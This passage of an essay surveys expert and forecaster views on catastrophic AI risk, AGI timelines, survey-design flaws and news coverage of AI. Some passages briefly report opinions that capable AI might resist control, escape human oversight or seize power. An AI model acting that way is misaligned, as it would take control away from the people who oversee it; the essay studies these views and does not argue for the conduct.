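The definition of catastrophe explains much of the difference from the other surveys. An outcome counted if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of something like privacy or democratic norms. Grey and Segerie's threshold is about 800 times as many people. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could meet the MIT definition without killing anyone. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The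 risks overlap heavily, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but the panel clearly saw catastrophe as more than a remote possibility.

Even if governments and companies made pragmatic, affordable efforts to reduce the dangers, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Only some of these involve AI acting against people's wishes. The panel also included bank risk managers and government policymakers, so its answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers think. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, though MIT reports that the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

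### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results using an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built and tested the guidance systems knew how many things could go wrong, and were unsure how accurate the missiles would be. Officials who relied on the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. People who opposed the programme were further still from the technology, and were full of doubt. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the technology, the line falls and then rises again, and MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

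If this holds for AI, the people who train the most advanced models should be the least sure what will happen, and people one step removed, such as investors or researchers who only use the models, should be the most confident.

The UCL survey is weak evidence for the idea, although the team thinks its results support it. The survey shows that researchers hold many different opinions, but each of them could still be quite certain. The team didn't measure how close respondents were to frontier models. The closest substitute is where they worked, and Karanam reports that about the same share of respondents in academia and industry named existential risk. Researchers in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much.

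The statements of lab staff in 2026 are a better test, though a rough one. Some gave much higher figures than Hubinger's. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman (2026) in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

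These people sound more alarmed than most academics, but this doesn't necessarily contradict MacKenzie, because alarm is different from certainty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is fairly confident that humanity will survive, while someone who puts it at 50% has no idea. By that standard, Irving is as uncertain as anyone can be, and the typical published researcher is much surer. The two most certain people quoted in this debate are probably Yampolskiy and LeCun, who are at opposite extremes, and neither works at a leading frontier lab. But distance from the technology can't explain LeCun's confidence, because he has spent decades building AI.

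The pattern fits MacKenzie's idea reasonably well, but a simpler explanation is that people who are worried about AI are more likely to work on safety, as several of these staff do, and to speak up, as with the replies to Coxon. If Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more concerned, that difference would also be particular to the labs, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among published researchers.

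A survey could test MacKenzie's theory directly by asking lab staff, academics and investors for the lowest and highest probabilities of extinction they consider reasonable. If the theory is right, the people who train the models will give wide ranges and investors will give narrow ones.

### What answers from 2023 and 2024 can still show

The largest surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its website still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, and even those answers would now be two years old.

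Opinion may have changed a great deal since the 2023 survey. Its respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, and AI agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Researchers who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics so much might now give different answers about danger too, though nobody can tell from the 2023 data how different.

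The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5% when AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016, years before ChatGPT or the statement on extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, when public warnings became far more prominent, the share who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers simply pick up their fears from the news. The earlier answers also provide a baseline for judging whether people who spoke out in September 2026 were admitting an old belief or had adopted a new one. Many published researchers had expressed much the same view in anonymous surveys for years, but lab staff made most of that month's statements, and their views may have had a different history.

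A more recent survey suggests that researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. The two results can't show how many researchers have changed their minds, because the 2023 question was about optimism and respondents had to assume that every AI project would speed up or slow down together. Somebody who would welcome slower progress on those terms might still oppose a slowdown that only some companies or countries observed.

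## How far disagreement about AGI timelines explains disagreement about risk

People who expect AGI to arrive late often see no reason to debate its dangers now. Ng's 2015 remark about overpopulation on Mars is the best-known version of this argument. The argument also suggests that people who fear a catastrophe may differ from those who dismiss the fear mainly in expecting AGI sooner, and that the two groups would mostly agree about the risk if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

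Expecting AGI to arrive late is a fair reason to be less alarmed. A danger that first appears in 2090 has little time to do harm before 2100, and people in the 2080s will know far more about it than anyone does today. It is a weaker reason to postpone the debate, because preparation can also take decades. If countries needed thirty years to negotiate an AI treaty and build the means to enforce it, someone who expected AGI in thirty years would want them to start now.

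80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of their disagreement with the worried camp is about when it might happen.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Forecasts of AGI can differ simply because forecasters use the term for different things. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026 for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of the report, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction. The report does grade its old predictions, and quite strictly. It counted two of the previous year's ten as correct,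 five as partly correct and three as wrong.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines AGI more carefully. LEAP is a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public. It is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their colleagues. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. However, a footnote in the same paper sets a higher bar, describing the milestone as AI that beats "the top human performance".

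*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a much narrower milestone, called an automated coder. AI reaches it when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this is mid-2028.

AI might replace programmers at one company in 2028 and still take another two decades to outperform the best lawyers and accountants, so a forecast of the first for 2028 is compatible with a forecast of AGI in 2050. Kokotajlo would disagree with such a slow forecast because he expects automated coding to speed up everything after it, but readers couldn't tell that from the two dates alone.

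Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* reports that the same researchers gave a 10% chance of the first milestone by 2027 and of the second by 2037. A journalist could therefore report any of four dates, from 2027 to 2116, as the one when AI researchers expect machines to match people.

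### When different groups expect it

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The table compares their AGI date with others.

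| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can do over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms highly skilled professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
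| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI can do every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI can do every occupation | 2116 |

Differences in definition are probably too small to explain why the safety leaders expect AGI seventeen years earlier than LEAP's experts do. The leaders' definition includes physical jobs such as building and cutting hair, and one respondent said that leaving these out would make the date one to three years earlier. On the other hand, it only requires that such machines could be built, whereas LEAP requires a product that people can buy.

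The real gap is in fact wider than seventeen years. LEAP's 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it does arrive by then, the experts give a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

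The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s, the date to compare with the safety leaders' 2033. This estimate is approximate because the calculation treats the medians as one person's forecast.

Even a forecaster with LEAP's late median date for AGI gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039, which weakens the case for waiting. Most people would want to discuss a one-in-five chance of something dangerous happening within thirteen years, whatever date they thought most likely.

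A single forecaster's uncertainty can be as large as the disagreement between camps. In January 2026 Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, still gave superintelligence a one-in-ten chance of arriving after 2195. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The experts' professions explained very little. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry differed significantly in only 7.8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

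The safety leaders are a much less varied group. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 is unlikely to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and so is unlikely to be invited to such a summit. The organisers accepted that their sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention. This selection would make early AGI dates and high risk estimates appear together in the safety community even if neither belief caused the other.

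Sceptics of short timelines often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

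This result doesn't directly show when respondents expect AGI. A researcher may think that AGI requires a new idea and expect somebody to have that idea next year. The result is also compatible with UCL's finding that about half of AI researchers think AGI is inevitable. It is unclear whether the respondents would count the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem as a scaled-up version of the systems they knew in early 2025 or as something new.

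Many survey respondents who doubted scaling still cared about risk. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. With 76% doubting scaling, at least 53% must have held both views if everyone answered both questions (76 + 77 − 100). However, some may have been thinking of risks like biased hiring software rather than extinction.

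### A question about what colleagues will say

LEAP asked its panellists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen, rather than simply asking when they expect AGI. The institute uses questions like this so that it can score the forecasts later by counting votes, even if people never agree on whether a system is really AGI.

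Each answer mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Critics first noticed this problem in a different question, from LEAP's first round in 2025. That question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

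*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* gives the example of two people who predict that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, one 51% sure and the other 99% sure. Both should answer 30%, because the answer is a percentage of people, not a probability, so their answers don't show the large difference in their confidence.

Even if LEAP had asked for the probability that the panel would call progress rapid, the answer could still be misleading. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example:

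1. A forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid.
2. If it is rapid, she expects the panel to recognise this 90% of the time, which gives 0.23 × 0.90 = 21%.
3. If it isn't, she expects the panel to call it rapid by mistake 20% of the time, which gives 0.77 × 0.20 = 15%.
4. She should therefore say there is a 36% chance that the panel will call progress rapid, although she thinks the chance of rapid progress is only 23%.

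The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking questions they could score, and argued that a panel's judgement deserves more trust than any one member's. They also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error did not invalidate the report but recommended also asking people directly what they believe. This seems the best solution, since an extra question adds little work.

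The same critic also thought the slowest scenario included far too much progress to count as slow. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the survey's designers replied that some people had said the opposite, that AI had already reached this level. Forecasters' disagreement about the future may partly come from disagreement about what AI can do today.

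The 2026 question about AGI avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for a probability and a year. But the answers still depend on how respondents expect their colleagues on the panel to vote. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2040, while someone who thinks an impressive product will lead the panel to declare AGI too soon should give an earlier year than the one in which they expect it. LEAP is also due to run only until 2028, so the vote that would settle the question may never take place.

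### How much rapid progress adds to the risk

LEAP's next round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) starts with a relatively small disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

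The public's lower figure is surprising, because pollsters usually find ordinary people more worried about AI than experts are. Perhaps people who tell a pollster that AI could threaten human survival are expressing unease without having a particular accident in mind. LEAP's public panel is also made up mostly of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so it may not be typical even after the institute reweighted the answers to match the population.

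The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
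|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts on the panel judged a catastrophe this century five times as likely if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the main reason is that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would ever grow that large. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

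The slow column covers only the years to 2030, and AGI could still arrive in 2050 or 2070. The 2% includes the danger from a later arrival, and such a low figure suggests that experts think a few extra decades would make AGI much safer. This supports the common claim that timelines matter, and it also gives people a reason to use those decades well.

To see how much disagreement these figures could explain, suppose that Anna and Ben both accept LEAP's estimates of 2% and 10% for this century, and that progress can only be slow or rapid. Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and Ben gives it 80%.

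- Anna's total risk: 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%
- Ben's total risk: 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 2% = 8.4%

Ben's estimate of the risk is three times Anna's, entirely because they disagree about timelines. If they agreed about how fast AI would progress, they would agree about the risk.

Anyone who accepts LEAP's figures must arrive at a total between 2% and 10%, however sure they are about the pace of progress. Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying within the next ten years above 10%. The median LEAP expert gives a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050, even if progress is rapid. The rapid scenario already has machines equalling or beating the best people at almost everything within four years, so expecting even faster progress can't fully explain Hubinger's higher estimate. He must also think that such machines are more dangerous than the median expert does.

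Beliefs about timelines and danger also amplify each other's effect on estimates of total risk. If Ben and Anna both raised their estimate of the risk from rapid progress from 10% to 40%, Ben's total would rise to 32.4%, but Anna's only to 5.8%. The date would not affect the estimate of someone who thought rapid progress no riskier than slow progress. Two people can therefore argue about when AGI will arrive without noticing that the date matters much more to one person's risk estimate than to the other's.

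The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the next round, held in June and July 2026. It deals with benefits and gives no new date for AGI, so LEAP's date of 2050 predates the July break-ins and the Navier–Stokes proof.

### People who agree on dates but not on danger

The summit survey offers a more direct test, because each safety leader gave both a date and a probability. Half of them put AGI between 2031 and 2036, so they broadly agreed about timing. But their estimates of existential risk ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

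People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The figure would probably be larger in a group with a wider range of timelines. Nobody in this group expected AGI later than 2045, and comparing people who expect it in 2031 with people who expect it in 2036 can't show how someone who expects it in 2100 would view the risk.

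Some of the remaining variation came from respondents reading the question's wording differently. One put human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which would not necessarily make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if humanity lost control and few or none of its values survived. The safety leaders' median of 25% is therefore not directly comparable with LEAP's 10%, which covers only deaths.

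Timelines mattered more when the organisers asked how people tackling existential risk should spend their resources. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of a misaligned AI seizing power, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Perhaps people who roughly agree about how bad the danger is still disagree about how urgently to work on it, and an outsider could easily mistake this for disagreement about how bad the danger is.

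LEAP's data could show much more about this than a summit can, because all its panellists estimated the risk on the assumption that AI progresses rapidly, which removes most of their disagreement about timing. If these estimates cluster closely around their median of 10%, timelines explain much of the disagreement about risk, but if they vary almost as much as the panellists' overall estimates, timelines explain little. The published medians don't show how widely the estimates vary.

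### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues studied arguments rather than numbers in their analysis of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models separately broke down each guest's arguments, including unstated premises, and a third compared both versions with the source and produced a final one. On existential risk, this process produced 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones.

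The models judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments. The table compares what guests talked about with their root disagreements, which are those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other figures.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
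|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About a quarter of the root disagreements are about forecasts, including forecasts of when AGI will arrive. But many of these forecasts are not about dates. LeCun, for example, predicts that everyone will have a personal AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them. Disagreement about timelines therefore accounts for an unknown part of that quarter.

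Forecasts still make up a share of root disagreements two and a half times as large as their share of premises. Their share is even higher in arguments about jobs, where they account for nearly half of root disagreements. Guests there argue mainly about whether AI will create new work as fast as it destroys old work. In the extinction debate, guests more often disagree about cause and effect, such as whether a very capable system would come to resist control.

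LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can control the risks of advanced AI. LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants will block harmful persuasion much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that engineers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, while the system kept changing itself.

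Koçak and colleagues trace this partly to disagreement about whether progress will be gradual and whether anyone could recover from a failure. A third root disagreement is whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a danger that allows no second try. Four further disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed on whether progress will be gradual.

This is good evidence that risk depends on how fast AI advances relative to safety work, but not that it depends on when AGI arrives. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both expect superintelligence in 2045 and still disagree about whether it would appear over ten years or ten days.

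The podcast's guests seldom give a late date as their main reason for optimism. Only ten of their optimistic arguments, from ten speakers, rested on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another six relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because it was designed and did not evolve, which would leave little reason to fear AGI even if it arrived next year. Field found a similar belief among people with the "controllable tool" outlook.

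The method counts disagreements but doesn't measure how much each one contributes to a difference in p(doom). A single forecast about timing might change someone's estimate more than ten causal disputes do. The models may also miss disputes about definitions, because guests left many of their definitions unstated. If one guest says AGI is near and another says it is far away, the analysis may record a disagreement about timing when the two mean different things by "AGI".

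### Two attempts to bring opponents together

In the summer of 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Individuals differed far more than the medians suggest. The middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

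The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups closer, but few participants changed their minds. In April and May 2023 it tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

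The first estimate is more than 160 times the second. LEAP's experts thought rapid progress would multiply the risk by five, and an effect of similar size would explain only a small part of this gap. The comparison is rough because the two projects asked different people about different outcomes, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

Neither side moved substantially towards the other. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. They expected one of the best cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. If they were right, people like them will still disagree widely even after several years of clear evidence about AI's progress.

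The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. This is the best evidence that the groups disagree partly about when AI would cause harm. But the question also covered a wider range of harms, so some of the agreement may come from the sceptics finding very low wellbeing more plausible than extinction.

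Rosenberg later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates" (2025). Koçak and colleagues regard it as independent support for their conclusion, since both projects traced the disagreement mainly to causal beliefs and forecasts rather than moral values. The matching results are encouraging because the methods were so different. Rosenberg's study used months of conversation among 22 people, who could challenge each other's hidden assumptions, while Koçak and colleagues used recordings of guests who mostly never met.

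### What happened as AI moved faster than expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on them, and that both had done much better than educated members of the public. This result doesn't support the argument, often made, that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction deserve more trust because of their better record. It doesn't favour the experts' higher estimates either and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, success with ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting extremely rare events.

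Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, and forecasters have kept doing so. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

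LEAP's experts had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI agents solved one within about a year. That is consistent with the forecast, which covered any date up to 2040, but the most doubtful quarter of the experts had put the chance at 30% or less.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against eighteen months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which may have inclined him to favour those who predicted fast progress, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

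Some forecasters have changed their dates in response. Within three months, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thinks the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, rather than every five and a half months. He also lowered the standard AI must meet, from handling projects that would take a person three years to handling those that would take one. LEAP's experts changed their views less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

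Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected advanced AI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but their estimates of risk did not rise. The median date for AI that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The two surveys reached different people, and the 2023 one invited authors from more journals and conferences, so a change in who answered may be hiding a real link between timelines and risk estimates. Still, the results don't show the clear rise that the strongest version of the timelines explanation predicts.

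## How journalists report catastrophic AI risk

Few people read expert surveys or forecasting reports, and most who hear about them do so through journalists. Some critics say the press spreads panic about killer robots, while others say it repeats whatever technology companies tell it. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, reviews research on both complaints. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton once called AI coverage "sensationalised crap". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, describes an "AI panic" in which journalists favour claims about extinction because frightening stories get attention. Gebru, who co-wrote the critical reply to the 2023 pause letter, complains that news organisations hype AI in every boom without checking what they printed in the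 last one.

### How often the press mentions extinction

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype?* that three leading American newspapers hardly mentioned extinction in their articles about AI shortly before ChatGPT's release, which is evidence against the claim that journalists were spreading panic. They studied 208 articles with AI as a central topic, published between July 2021 and June 2022: 100 from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three trained graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as whether an article stressed AI's benefits or its costs. A test on some of the articles showed that the students generally agreed in their coding.

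The coverage was cautious. Most articles made no grand promises about AI, and articles saying it had fallen short of earlier hopes outnumbered those predicting a revolution. Nine in ten focused on the present. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them were usually complaining about hype.

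Benefits still dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead comes from The Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half the sample and where benefits dominated in 58% of articles. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 50 of 108 articles and benefits in 37. So neither accusation fits these papers well for that year. But Vicsek and colleagues suspect that coverage since ChatGPT's release has contained more "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe.

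For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a database of online news to find English-language articles about AI published from January 2022 to October 2024. They obtained the text of 42,853 articles from national outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out 16,312 articles that described some harm and sorted the harms into categories, which two of the researchers had developed by sorting 1,060 harms by hand.

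| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, bias, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive or dangerous material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

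An article could count in several rows. The existential row represents about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team collected.

However, the average covers nearly three years, so it could hide a few weeks of intense coverage, such as those after the extinction statement of May 2023. It also counts a passing mention the same as a front-page headline. The existential row leaves out some reports of possible catastrophes, because the team put chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons under content safety. GPT-4o put about 15% of the hand-sorted harms into a plainly wrong category, and the team dropped six other categories from the comparison because the model handled them badly. Because of paywalls and missing pages, the team could obtain only about a quarter of the articles it had selected, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented.

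Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined this political difference more closely. The researchers collected 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period, of which 12,385 described a harm. GPT-4o sorted these harms into seven standard categories, and its results closely matched the researchers' own sorting of a sample of 300. For the 7,893 American articles, the researchers used Media Bias Fact Check's ratings of each outlet's political leaning.

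One category covered safety failures of every kind, from unreliable chatbots to human extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that don't work properly, such as ChatGPT with its crude, easily broken guardrails. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI that might escape human control or wipe out humankind. They also covered malicious use more often (43% of articles, against 36% for left-leaning outlets), although some of the misuse they described was the government making AI "woke". Left-leaning outlets covered economic, social and environmental harms more often (37% against 26%).

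The contrast over extinction is weaker evidence than these percentages because it comes from examples the researchers quote, not from a count. Right-leaning outlets also supplied only about 460 of the American articles. YouGov found in September 2026 that far more liberals than conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, although conservatives should be the more worried group if readers simply absorbed what their preferred outlets stressed. The outlets may have changed their emphasis since 2024, or readers' fears may come from other sources.

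The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The study covers June 2020 to September 2023, which includes the launch of ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed. They found less hype than critics allege. All three newspapers instead treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and its consequences as uncertain.

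The two researchers call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part as well as describing it. All three papers, for instance, compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Such comparisons give readers an idea of how bad the danger might be, but not of how likely it is.

Magalhães argues that journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. On this account, even a frightening article can help AI companies if it leaves readers thinking that nobody could stop the technology. But about half the researchers in the UCL survey also thought AGI inevitable, so a journalist who writes as if it is may be repeating a common expert opinion rather than a company's message.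 The university's summary doesn't give the number of articles the study covered or how often they presented AI as inevitable.

### Who gets quoted

The case that journalists rely on companies is stronger than the case that they spread panic. Nielsen describes a Reuters Institute study of British news in 2018 that found nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that the press covered AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies from various countries found that coverage was mostly positive about AI and emphasised economics.

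Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, examined who interprets AI for newspaper readers. They took one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries: the Wall Street Journal and New York Post in the US, the Guardian and the Sun in the UK, Süddeutsche Zeitung and Bild in Germany, and Tages-Anzeiger and Blick in Switzerland. Their search covered November 2020 to November 2022, ending two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Eleven trained coders read the articles, kept the 1,588 that offered an interpretation of AI, and recorded who offered each interpretation.

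Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, business people 13%, scientists 12%, experts from outside science 6% and politicians 3%. Of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, business people supplied 36%, slightly more than scientists, at 31%. Interpretations most often presented AI as progress and least often raised questions of ethics. Among those who spoke about AI in sweeping terms, politicians and business people were the most likely to be euphoric, while campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science tended to be apocalyptic.

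Zai and colleagues also analysed the articles with software, which put politicians' share of the voices at 33%, ten times the human coders' figure. The software counted people who appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were interpreting AI, so an article saying that a minister visited a laboratory would have counted as giving the minister a voice. Automated figures about who dominates the news may be misleading unless someone has checked them by hand.

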